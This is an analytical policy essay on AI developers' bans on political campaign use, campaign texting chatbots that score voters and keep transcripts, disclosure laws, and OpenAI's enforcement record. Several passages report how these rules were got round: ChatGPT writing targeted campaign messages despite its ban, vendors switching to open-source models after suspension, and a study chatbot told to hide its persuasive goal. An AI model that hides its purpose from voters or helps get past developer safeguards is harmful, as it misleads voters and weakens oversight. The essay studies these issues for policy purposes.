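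OpenAI's ban covers honest appeals along with deceptive ones, while Anthropic's current rules target deception and the exploitation of vulnerable people. *Political Spam* (2024), a law review comment, compares two similar approaches for governments. A ban on unsolicited bulk email would reduce the number of messages, while labels and fixed sender names would reduce the burden each message places on recipients.

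A company's ban on fundraising copy can do little to reduce the number of messages, which was already huge before AI assistants. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a deadline is fake. It mainly hurts campaigns that ask honestly. Representative Pramila Jayapal sent supporters screenshots of other senders' worst texts under the subject line "nothing will ever make us treat you like this". OpenAI bars ChatGPT from writing either that email for her list or the texts she was criticizing. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns told Axios that OpenAI should have taken a more precise approach.

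Narrower rules work only if the assistant can recognize what they forbid. The table shows how much the assistant could learn from a draft message.

| Tactic | What the draft shows | What else the assistant would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reply, friend request or official notice | The false format | Usually nothing |
| Matching claim | The claim and its size | Whether anyone has pledged the money |
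| Deadline | The date and the supposed consequence | Whether anything happens when it passes |
| Guilt or alarm | The wording | How much pressure the developer allows |
| Preticked monthly gift | Nothing, unless the assistant also builds the donation page | The settings on that page |
| Repeated requests to someone with impaired judgment | Nothing | The donor's condition and giving history |

An assistant could refuse to write the fake formats today with few mistakes. For matches and deadlines, it could ask who is funding the match or what happens when the deadline passes, and leave the claim out if the user has no answer. Many fundraisers copy these phrases out of habit, and a question might stop some of them, though a dishonest user can make up an answer. The assistant could also calculate what an "800% MATCH" would require and point out that a candidate probably can't deliver it.

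When an assistant is only drafting messages, a rule against targeting people with impaired judgment would do the least of these rules, though it sounds like the most important. If Bonica is right, campaigns don't have to target these donors, because an alarming email to the whole list will reach them anyway. A chatbot could do more to protect them because it can read their replies. If a man writes that he is looking forward to dinner with the president, or asks the same question for the fourth time, the chatbot could stop asking for money and pass the conversation to a person.

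The donation platforms ActBlue and WinRed have the best information, since they can see when somebody has given 40 times in a week, and they also control the preticked boxes. ActBlue banned unverified matching claims and the impersonation of candidates in 2025. Over the next four months, donations to the PACs Bonica tracks were 33% higher than in the same months of 2023. This is no evidence that banning particular phrases reduced the money these groups collect, though it doesn't prove that the rule failed, because Democratic donors may have been more motivated in 2025.

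## What voters are told and what campaigns learn about them

Most proposals to let campaigns use AI assistants depend on disclosure, but a campaign can disclose some things and not others. Besides disclosing the sender and the use of AI, it could tell voters why it contacted them, what it records and who will read it (data disclosure). Data disclosure became a practical question in the 2026 midterms, when chatbots held tens of thousands of text conversations with voters and campaigns could read the transcripts.

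### From first text to transcript

A campaign first decides what the chatbot may talk about. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that clients of the texting vendor Convos upload candidate biographies, platforms, policies and event details. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), Convos co-founder Tom Carroll says Convos differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's data. But these chatbots run on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT, so the model still composes each reply, even if it takes its facts from the campaign's material.

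Next, the campaign picks the recipients and the opening text goes out. It is unclear how often a person sends it. The strategist Eric Wilson told NPR that a person does in almost all cases, but Campaigns & Elections and CBS News describe the AI agent sending it.

The wording of the opening text also varies. CBS News tried a Convos demonstration that imitated Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and explained how to opt out. "Agent" could easily mean a person, and the chatbot called itself a "digital assistant" only when CBS News asked whether it was a campaign worker.

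Before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, an outside group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided. The text offered the help of "a virtual assistant" with questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, but it may not have identified the sender. The part that Wisconsin Public Radio quotes mentions Taylor but not the group, so unless the rest of the text named the group, a voter could have thought that Taylor's own campaign was writing. Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control what outside groups did.

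If the voter replies, the model writes an answer from the approved material. The Democratic firm Vector Political uses a second model to check that answer for incorrect information. This check is unlikely to catch a false claim that comes from the approved material. The model may also give false answers when voters ask about other subjects. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) describes a test in which Ashley, an AI phone caller used by a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, answered accurately about the candidate's positions but gave false information in an off-topic conversation.

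As the conversation goes on, Convos rates the voter's support from 0 to 100, where 0 means she despises the candidate and 100 means she is ready to work for the campaign. Canvassers have long rated voters too, often from 1 to 5. But a chatbot can also keep every word of the conversation, while a canvasser usually records only the rating and perhaps a short note.

The campaign can then read the transcript. A small staff couldn't read thousands of transcripts, but a language model can summarize them. Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes* argues that this ability to collect and summarize what voters say has received far too little attention compared with AI-written content.

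One of Vector's conversations shows how much a voter may reveal. At the start, the chatbot told a woman that it was a "digital assistant". After 30 to 45 minutes, she began to write about coming to terms with her parents' racism, and later said she had never told anyone this. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, was watching live.

The woman had been told she was talking to an AI, which may even have made the conversation feel more private than it was. Someone who believes she is confiding in a machine has little reason to expect a consultant to read her messages. Andrew Missey, the other co-founder of Convos, said that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI. His evidence was anecdotal, but if he is right, campaigns that disclose the AI may learn more about those voters than campaigns that hide it.

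The vendors and their clients supplied all the available figures on how many people take part:

| Sender | Outreach | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | About 400 conversations | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Vector, all clients in the 2026 cycle | More than 3 million texts | More than 35,000 conversations | 1.2% |

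The Wisconsin response rate is well below the 5% to 10% that Santalucia gave NPR. The two groups may count replies differently, and voters in a court election may be less interested than voters in a race for Congress.

### Ace Parsi's campaign

Parsi, the reluctant customer from West Virginia, had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lacked local support. He said using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He was running against Republican Congressman Riley Moore in a heavily Republican state, and thought the tool might help voters feel that somebody was listening.

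Parsi's campaign told voters at the start of each conversation that they were texting with a chatbot, and it planned to have human phone bankers follow up. "It's not like we're hiding anything," he told CBS News. His campaign manager, Monica Biddix, said the campaign received every chat, with a summary and a score for how closely the voter agreed with Parsi.

Reading 400 chats at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. A busy campaign would probably read the summaries and sort by score, so the model's rating would largely determine which voters got a person's attention. Parsi phoned the strong opponents. He said that most elected officials talk to people who already agree with them. Parsi, who was born in Iran, connected his interest in hearing from opponents with having lived under an authoritarian government.

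Other campaigns may use the score to decide whom not to contact, for example by dropping likely opponents from their turnout reminders. The voter would give the same answers and receive the same AI disclosure as in Parsi's campaign, but her answers would help a candidate she dislikes decide not to remind her to vote.

A voter who criticized Parsi by text and then got a call from him would also have realized that the campaign had stored her words under her name, which she wouldn't learn from a chatbot's introduction. Some people would have welcomed the call, and others would have wished they had known about the record earlier.

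### What labels change

Experiments so far suggest that an AI label does little to make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

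*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found the same in live conversations. Its 1,500 British participants chatted about a policy with a bot they knew represented a campaign for that policy. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterward that they had been talking to a chatbot.

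Voters may recognize AI less readily in a text message than participants did in the British experiment. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author for their written arguments, 39% of readers thought a person had written them and 31% thought an AI had. A short campaign text probably resembles those arguments more than it resembles a long chat on a survey website. If so, disclosing AI use would correct more false beliefs in texting than it did in the British experiment, though it might still not change anyone's response to the message.

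Showing people the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect. A third group in the British experiment saw the AI label along with those instructions, which included the position the chatbot would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. All the participants already knew that a campaign was behind the conversation, so sender disclosure alone had not made them as wary. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from that of learning it had been told to hide it. An honest campaign would give no such order, so its disclosure might reduce persuasion less.

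A general warning about AI persuasion may work about as well as one that also says which side the chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present facts selectively. Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. An election office or a phone company could give the general warning, so voters may not have to rely on the campaign for protection. Either kind of warning could become less effective once people have seen it many times.

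AI labels don't weaken the message much, but they can damage people's opinion of the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about wanted to talk with them about it. People found the outreach less acceptable if a chatbot would hold the conversation than if a person would, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also judged the organization more harshly, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in the future. Their stated willingness to take part hardly changed.

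Studies of political ads have found a similar effect. New York University researchers showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates. Participants rated candidates less trustworthy and less appealing when the ads had AI labels, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Labeled attack ads hurt the attacker more than the target. Yet participants from both parties preferred labels whenever an ad used AI, even for something innocuous. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that in AAPC Foundation research, labels increased mistrust even when the ad contained nothing made with AI. These studies tested ads rather than private messages, but a campaign that expects a similar penalty has a reason not to disclose its use of AI unless a rule requires it.

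Disclosing the use of AI therefore does little to protect voters from persuasion, and an honest sender loses some goodwill by doing it. The better reason to disclose is that a voter may otherwise think a volunteer is giving up an evening to talk with her, and so misunderstand the relationship, whether or not she changes her vote.

### Sender disclosure in American law

A federal candidate's committee that sends more than 500 "substantially similar" emails must state who paid for them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*. The FEC's original 2002 rule covered only unsolicited email, but the current version has no such limit, so it also covers messages to subscribers. Candidates for state and local office follow state rules.

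The phrase "substantially similar" becomes a problem when an assistant writes many versions. Suppose a candidate for Congress has 30,000 email addresses and sends 60 segmented versions to groups of equal size:

30,000 ÷ 60 = 500 emails per version.

The rule applies only above 500. If each version counted separately, the candidate could leave the "paid for by" line off all 30,000 emails.

The FEC would probably treat personalized emails as substantially similar if they shared a template. For postal mail, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mass mailing* treats letters as substantially similar if they use much the same template or language and vary only in "non-material respects", such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. That definition expressly excludes email. But the FEC chose the threshold of 500 emails partly to keep "some symmetry" with the rules for mail, according to its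 *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002), so it would be natural to read "substantially similar" the same way for email.

On that reading, 30,000 emails that differ only in the greeting clearly need the disclaimer, but emails an assistant writes separately, about rents for one voter and schools for the next, may not. A change of subject seems material, though the FEC could reply that the messages still follow one set of instructions and ask for the same vote. The separate rule for messages that ask for money doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only "public communications", which don't include email according to FEC guidance. The simplest solution would be to count every email in a campaign's program, whatever its wording.

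This gap matters less for openly identified campaigns, which give their names anyway, than for political committees that would prefer not to. The gap is larger for text messages. The FEC has historically relaxed its disclaimer rule for texts with character limits, according to *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements for Small Digital Ads*. The consultants' trade group wants lawmakers to stay flexible, arguing that long disclaimers make political speech in short texts "impractical" (AAPC, 2025).

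But a useful disclosure can be short. A campaign could write: "I'm an AI assistant for Lee for Congress. Our staff can read this chat and will rate your support from it. Reply STOP to opt out. Paid for by Lee for Congress." That is 159 characters, and a standard text holds 160. The campaign would then need a second text to ask its question, which at three cents each would add $900 for 30,000 voters and double the cost of the first contact. The objection therefore has some merit for a small campaign, although it could move the line about staff and ratings to the chatbot's first reply and pay for it only when voters answer.

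### AI calls, automated texts and state laws

American law is stricter about AI voices than about AI texts. When an AI caller named Ashley began phoning Pennsylvania voters in December 2023, no rule directly covered it, and the national do-not-call list exempted political calls, according to Protagon's *Ασλεϊ*, a Greek report of a Reuters story. Weeks later, somebody used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A campaign therefore needs a voter's prior consent before an AI caller like Ashley calls her mobile phone. Some reports wrongly say that the ruling made AI calls illegal even with consent.

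The federal consent rule covers texts only if they are sent with an autodialer, and in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts people from a voter file generally doesn't work that way, so a campaign may often be able to text without consent even if no person presses "send". The rule also doesn't require the campaign to say that a machine is writing.

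Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a related rule in July 2026, NPR reported in a story carried by KERA News. Most states have no such requirement, and their laws on AI in campaigns mainly concern deepfakes.

In most of the country, then, campaigns, vendors and AI developers decide whether to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose this in the opening text but doesn't appear to require it. Anthropic requires disclosure from chatbots built on Claude, which is a stricter rule than most states impose.

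Political consultants disagree about whether they must tell voters when they use AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a survey in which 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to produce an entire ad with AI and not disclose it. The question was about ads, and even fewer might defend not telling a voter that they are having a private conversation with an AI.

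### European and Brazilian rules

The European Union has rules on all three kinds of disclosure, but they are split between two laws. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, requires political ads to be labeled as such and to name their sponsors. If a campaign uses personal data to target an ad, recipients must also get an explanation of the main criteria and logic used to select them.

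Besides requiring disclosure, the advertising law restricts targeting. Since October 2025, a campaign may use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person it concerns and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the campaign may not profile people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions. An American campaign that bought a file, guessed which voters were undecided and sent them targeted online ads would fail all three conditions.

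It is less clear whether the consent rule covers direct messages. The law's definition of political advertising includes messages that a party delivers "by any means", including through its own staff. The law exempts newsletters and similar messages to members and subscribers from the consent rule if the sender uses only subscription data and doesn't use personal data to select who gets which message. That exemption would be unnecessary if the rule didn't cover email. The most natural reading is that a party may send all its subscribers the same newsletter, but needs explicit consent to send renters and landlords different ones.

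Texts are harder to classify, because the consent rule covers "online" advertising and an ordinary text travels over the phone network. The law also doesn't settle what happens after a voter replies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* says that the law doesn't govern AI chatbots, which suggests that a campaign might need consent to choose who receives a first email but not to have a chatbot answer a voter's reply. General data protection law would still limit what the campaign did with a record of her political views.

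Strict rules on targeting can also reduce political communication overall. Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in the fall of 2025 and blamed the new law. An AI developer worried about liability might refuse to work with European campaigns, even if their voters had consented to being targeted.

Brazil's rules address campaign chatbots more directly. In 2024 its Superior Electoral Court allowed campaigns to use chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters if they clearly disclosed the AI, but prohibited simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A chatbot could therefore answer questions on a candidate's behalf, but services that imitate the candidate's voice in texts would be prohibited even with a label.

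The court's rules also prohibit mass instant messages to people who haven't consented. That restriction predates AI chatbots and applies no matter who or what writes the messages, so it deals with unwanted contact more directly than a label does. It would also rule out the Wisconsin program in anything like its actual form, since the group chose strangers it thought were undecided.

### Political profiles

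Sender disclosure lets a voter judge whose interests a message serves and complain to the right people, but it doesn't help her find out what the same campaign told her neighbor. AI disclosure keeps her from mistaking a machine for a volunteer, but she remains about as easy to persuade and may not realize that people can read the chat. Data disclosure can warn her before she confides something. None of these disclosures changes what the campaign inferred about her before writing to her.

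More than 1.1 million people in Wisconsin received texts because Defend Our Courts had classed them as undecided. If about 10,000 replied, nearly 1.1 million never had a conversation that could have confirmed or corrected the label. Wisconsin doesn't register voters by party, so the group must have guessed in most cases. Each voter could have learned from a sentence in the text that she was listed as undecided, but that would not have let her remove the label or find out who else had it.

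A profile drawn from a conversation is more accurate in one respect, because it begins with the voter's own words, but it is also more revealing. A score of 12 out of 100 indicates that she probably opposes the candidate, and the transcript may explain why, with details about her family, health or job. The score is still a model's interpretation, and it could be wrong if she was joking or was angry about the text message itself. She can't object to the score because she never sees it.

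Replying "STOP" ends the messages but doesn't necessarily delete the record of the conversation. That record may also outlast the campaign. Political organizations already share contact lists, and a losing candidate could pass transcripts to a party or another campaign. A woman who told a chatbot about her parents in October may not expect a different candidate to have the story two years later.

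Rules about the data would protect voters better than a longer introduction from the chatbot. A campaign could let voters see and correct their scores, get separate consent before sharing a transcript, and delete the conversations soon after the election. It could also instruct the chatbot to stop recording when a voter starts talking about family or health, though a model would sometimes miss the change of subject. Regulators and reporters might need the deleted transcripts to investigate false claims. An independent archive could keep copies without names for that purpose, but a detailed family story can identify someone even without a name.

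AI developers could write these conditions into their usage policies, and Anthropic's existing rule on scoring people may already cover some profiles. But a developer would have trouble checking whether a campaign had deleted its transcripts and scores, because the vendor and the campaign hold their own copies.

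## Whether a company ban keeps AI out of campaigns

Critics of OpenAI's ban argue that it stops only the campaigns that obey it. Some campaigns clearly break it, and two candidates have apparently said in federal filings that they did. But a rule that many people break can still change what others do. Nearly all the public evidence is about OpenAI's ban, because no comparable cases seem to have become public from the years when Anthropic banned campaigning.

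### OpenAI's enforcement record

FiscalNote (2023) announced in an April 19 press release that it was adding ChatGPT to VoterVoice, which interest groups use to send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. OpenAI objected, and FiscalNote rewrote the release. Semafor called this the first known case of OpenAI policing how a customer advertised its technology. FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules. It is unclear whether OpenAI also checked what VoterVoice's users later wrote.

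That August, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and another urging city dwellers in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. At the time, OpenAI's rules prohibited campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups, but the classifier the company was building was meant to detect large volumes of text, so it would have missed a single message even if it had worked perfectly.

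Kim Malfacini of OpenAI told the Post that the company didn't want to accidentally block legitimate material, such as disease-prevention campaigns or marketing for small businesses. A hospital that wants to remind women in their 40s about mammograms would make much the same request as the Post did. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation repeated the Post's test with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription and got personalized campaign ads in about five minutes.

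OpenAI took its first known action against a political campaign tool in January 2024. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips for president, had hired the startup Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which imitated Phillips's voice in conversations with voters. The website told visitors that the bot was an AI and might make mistakes. Spectrum News (2024) reports that OpenAI suspended Delphi's account after the Washington Post pointed out in an article that OpenAI's rules banned campaign use. OpenAI cited its rules against campaign use and against impersonating people without consent, so an honest chatbot that didn't imitate anyone might have lasted longer.

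The super PAC's co-founder, Matt Krisiloff, had already asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. He told the Post that the open-source version stayed online until Delphi disabled it because of the suspension. Delphi then apologized and barred all political organizations and individuals from its platform. The suspension therefore affected more than one bot, but it didn't stop others, such as the makers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s chatbot, from changing suppliers.

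In February 2024 the Indonesian consultant Yose Rizal told Reuters that his app Pemilu.AI used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write local campaign strategies and speeches, and that he had sold its services to 700 legislative candidates (*Generative AI faces major test in election*, 2024). Reuters could not confirm the sales. OpenAI said it was investigating, but that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election.

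Rizal had presented the app openly to journalists in Jakarta in July 2023, according to Tempo's *Artificial Intelligence-based Campaign Platform PEMILU.AI Launched for 2024 General Elections* (2023). Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* reports that the digital coordinator for Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidency, said his campaign's platform also used OpenAI's technology. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that OpenAI probably doesn't have an accurate picture of how people use its models. Semafor had asked in 2023 whether the company could enforce its rules as well in other languages as in English.

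In June 2024 OpenAI shut down the tools behind two AI "candidates", according to CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024). One was VIC, a chatbot that a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, wanted to put on the ballot for mayor. The candidates were stunts more than outreach, but the shutdowns show that OpenAI could act in a small local race once the race made the news.

OpenAI responded to the FiscalNote, Dean.Bot and Indonesian cases after they had been publicized. That pattern may reflect which cases become public more than how OpenAI finds violations, since a company has little reason to announce that it has closed a county candidate's account. Still, the public record contains no clear example of OpenAI's own software detecting a violation by an openly identified campaign.

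### Campaign use in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI came to depend more on enforcement in April 2025, when it stopped testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company would handle those risks through its limits on campaigning and lobbying and its monitoring of how people used the models.

*Confused by AI?*, a guide from the trade publication Campaigns & Elections available by August 2025, passed on consultants' advice that campaigns start with an accessible tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Jonathan Barnes of the Democratic firm Authentic recommended building custom versions of ChatGPT for tasks such as creating social media content. The entries on ChatGPT and Claude don't mention that both developers restricted campaign use. OpenAI's current rules allow campaigns to follow much of the advice, such as summarizing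 polls, but don't allow them to mass-produce posts for a candidate.

Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that the National Democratic Training Committee released a playbook for using AI. Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026) quotes a June 2026 New York Times report that strategists in both parties who had been wary of AI were "now rushing" to adopt it. The Times also found resistance from voters and campaign staff.

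The Post's 2026 analysis of campaign finance reports, quoted on Slashdot, found that 39 congressional candidates had paid for an OpenAI subscription. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid the company. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Among the candidates, Representative Mike Lawler of New York spent the most, about $3,260 since 2025, according to Ekonomim.

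Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal work, so a payment to OpenAI isn't a violation. But two candidates wrote in their federal filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. They probably didn't know this broke OpenAI's rules or didn't expect the company to enforce them. A third candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalize messages or make synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

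The filings almost certainly miss most of the campaigns' AI use. The two major parties could have had around 940 nominees for the 435 House seats and about 35 Senate seats at stake, so 39 candidates would be at most 4% of that number. Yet most political consultants use AI every day. The filings don't show a payment from the candidate to OpenAI when a consultant holds the subscription or when someone uses a free account.

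Vendors reveal even less. FiscalNote and Pemilu.AI named OpenAI's models, but CBS News says only that the texting agents of Convos and Vector Political run on the same kind of technology as Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. Convos's chatbots would break OpenAI's rules if they used an OpenAI model, but they might break no company's rules if they used a model whose developer allows campaign chatbots. Vector's more than 3 million texts are good evidence that campaigns use AI, but without knowing which model sent them, we can't tell whether anyone violated a ban.

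### What a developer can detect

A developer can measure how much text an account produces and notice when thousands of messages share a template. It can also read what a customer says about its business, or see that a campaign committee pays the bill. NPR's McLaughlin (2024) said OpenAI would presumably stop people from signing up with a campaign email address. She also said it was difficult to prove that someone had used a chatbot, particularly in local politics.

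Once a draft leaves the developer's system, the developer usually can't see who sends it or how staff edit it. Vendors may also submit requests for many clients through one business account, so the developer may not know which clients are candidates and which are charities unless the vendor says so.

Even good software would make many mistakes, because campaigns are a tiny share of the organizations that write in bulk. Suppose a developer has a million accounts that produce bulk messages, and 2,000 of them belong to campaigns. A classifier catches 90% of the campaigns and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

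2,000 × 90% = 1,800 campaigns

998,000 × 1% = 9,980 other accounts

About 85% of the 11,780 flagged accounts would belong to shops, charities and other innocent customers. The developer could pay people to check every flagged account, or set the software to flag fewer accounts and miss more campaigns. Closer monitoring would also mean reading more private drafts, and a candidate might reasonably object to that when the company's president funds a super PAC.

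Outsiders can help identify AI-generated images in campaign material, but they can do little to identify AI-written text. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it was adding an invisible watermark called SynthID to images made with its tools, and previewed a public website that checks for the mark. A reporter could use the site to check the picture on a candidate's mailer. The site doesn't check text, so a voter who suspects that AI wrote a message about rents has no similar way to find out whether a model wrote it, or which one.

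### Anthropic's 600 requests

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how its models respond to election requests. Its April 2026 test used 300 harmful and 300 legitimate prompts, all based on how people talk to Claude about elections.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 99.8% means it made one mistake in 600. Claude Opus 4.7 made none, but with only 300 harmful requests in the test, its true failure rate on such requests could still be about 1% (3 ÷ 300, by a standard rule of thumb), even if the ones tested were typical of what people ask.

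The test shows little about whether a ban on campaign use works. Anthropic still prohibited personalized campaign targeting in April, but it didn't say in its announcement whether any of the harmful requests came from an honest campaign seeking that kind of targeting. The models may have reliably refused to write lies about polling places but seldom refused to write tailored fundraising texts. The scores also don't measure whether Anthropic notices a customer who makes 30,000 requests that each look acceptable, or where a campaign goes after a refusal.

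In a separate test, Anthropic simulated longer conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step. Sonnet responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 94%. Those scenarios involved fake personas, so they don't measure how Claude treats openly identified candidates. But the lower scores may mean that a model's judgment is less reliable in long conversations, which campaign work often involves.

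### Changing models

A campaign or vendor that loses access to one model can use another. Semafor predicted in 2023 that even if OpenAI caught most violators, other companies would gladly help clients influence politics. The Democratic National Committee's ban on staff use of ChatGPT and Claude suggests that an organization may lose little by giving up particular assistants. An official told Axios that Gemini, which staff may use, works well with the committee's existing tools, and that they had used AI more in 2026.

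Open-weight models make a complete ban even harder. Their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. A license can forbid campaign use, but the developer can't suspend a copy someone else is running. Campaigns also don't need the most powerful model. Democratic staff got usable fundraising drafts from Google's Bard in 2023, and the better open-weight models passed that level long ago.

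The cost of running a model is unlikely to stop anyone. One research team paid five cents per conversation to run its political chatbot. At that rate, the 520 conversations that might follow 30,000 texts would cost $26. A model ten times as expensive would cost $260, still far less than the $900 for the texts. Setting up and checking the system is harder than paying for it. A candidate with one employee probably couldn't do it, but a vendor can do it once for all its clients.

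### Pointless, or only leaky

If campaigns can ignore the ban without consequences, it mostly burdens people who read the terms of service and follow them. ChatGPT's inconsistent refusals make the ban more unfair. The ban might also move work to less accountable groups. Consultants told the Post that they expected campaigns to hand more AI-made material to super PACs as the election approached, though mainly because voters distrust AI.

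The case for a leaky ban is that it doesn't need to catch everyone. Suppose breaking the rule carries a 2% chance of losing access. A campaign that would have to spend $1,000 of staff time replacing ChatGPT faces an expected loss of

2% × $1,000 = $20,

which is unlikely to deter it. A vendor with 100 clients paying $5,000 each could lose its whole business:

2% × 100 × $5,000 = $10,000.

Delphi's decision to drop every political customer fits this pattern. Vendors also build the chatbots and the systems for individualized messages, so a ban can discourage the most contested uses without stopping a press secretary from drafting an email with AI.

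But a vendor has to worry about that loss only if it stays with OpenAI. In 2024 Anthropic banned campaigning too, which left fewer good alternatives. Now that Anthropic allows campaign chatbots and individualized messages, OpenAI's ban probably affects which company's model a vendor uses more than whether voters hear from the vendor's chatbot.

The evidence that bans slow adoption is weak. Daily use among consultants rose from 34% to 57% in a year when OpenAI prohibited campaigning and Anthropic prohibited at least voter targeting. Most of that use was for internal tasks, which OpenAI now allows, and use might have risen faster without the bans. A ban can set a norm only if people know about it, and neither the trade advice nor the two candidates' filings suggest that everyone did.

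### Data that would help

The most important thing to learn is what campaigns that obey the ban do instead. If they write their own messages while rivals break the rule, the ban is unfair to them. If they switch to Gemini or Claude, the ban changes little. If many campaigns on both sides do without chatbots and individualized messages, the ban works even though some people break it.

OpenAI could publish how many accounts it has closed for campaigning, how many of those its own systems found, and how many closures it reversed. It has published reports on misuse since February 2024, but it describes them mainly as work against deception and covert influence. Researchers could also run regular tests like the Post's, making the same requests in several languages. Campaigns could list in their spending reports the models their vendors use.

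Anthropic's change of policy offers another test. If its ban on personalized targeting held, people should rarely have used Claude to tailor campaign messages before November 12, 2026, and should do so much more often in later races. Campaigning nearly stops after the midterms, so Anthropic would have to compare similar elections, such as special elections for Congress held before and after the change.

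Surveys could estimate how many campaigns break OpenAI's rule without asking anyone to confess. Researchers would give half of a group of consultants a list of four ordinary activities and ask only how many they had done. The other half would see the same list plus "used ChatGPT to write mass texts for a candidate". If the averages were 1.7 and 2.1, then

2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4,

so about 40% had done it. The method needs a large sample. With 213 consultants, the number in the trade association's 2026 survey, the margin of error would be about 27 percentage points if answers in each group had a standard deviation of one activity. With 2,000 it would be about 9.
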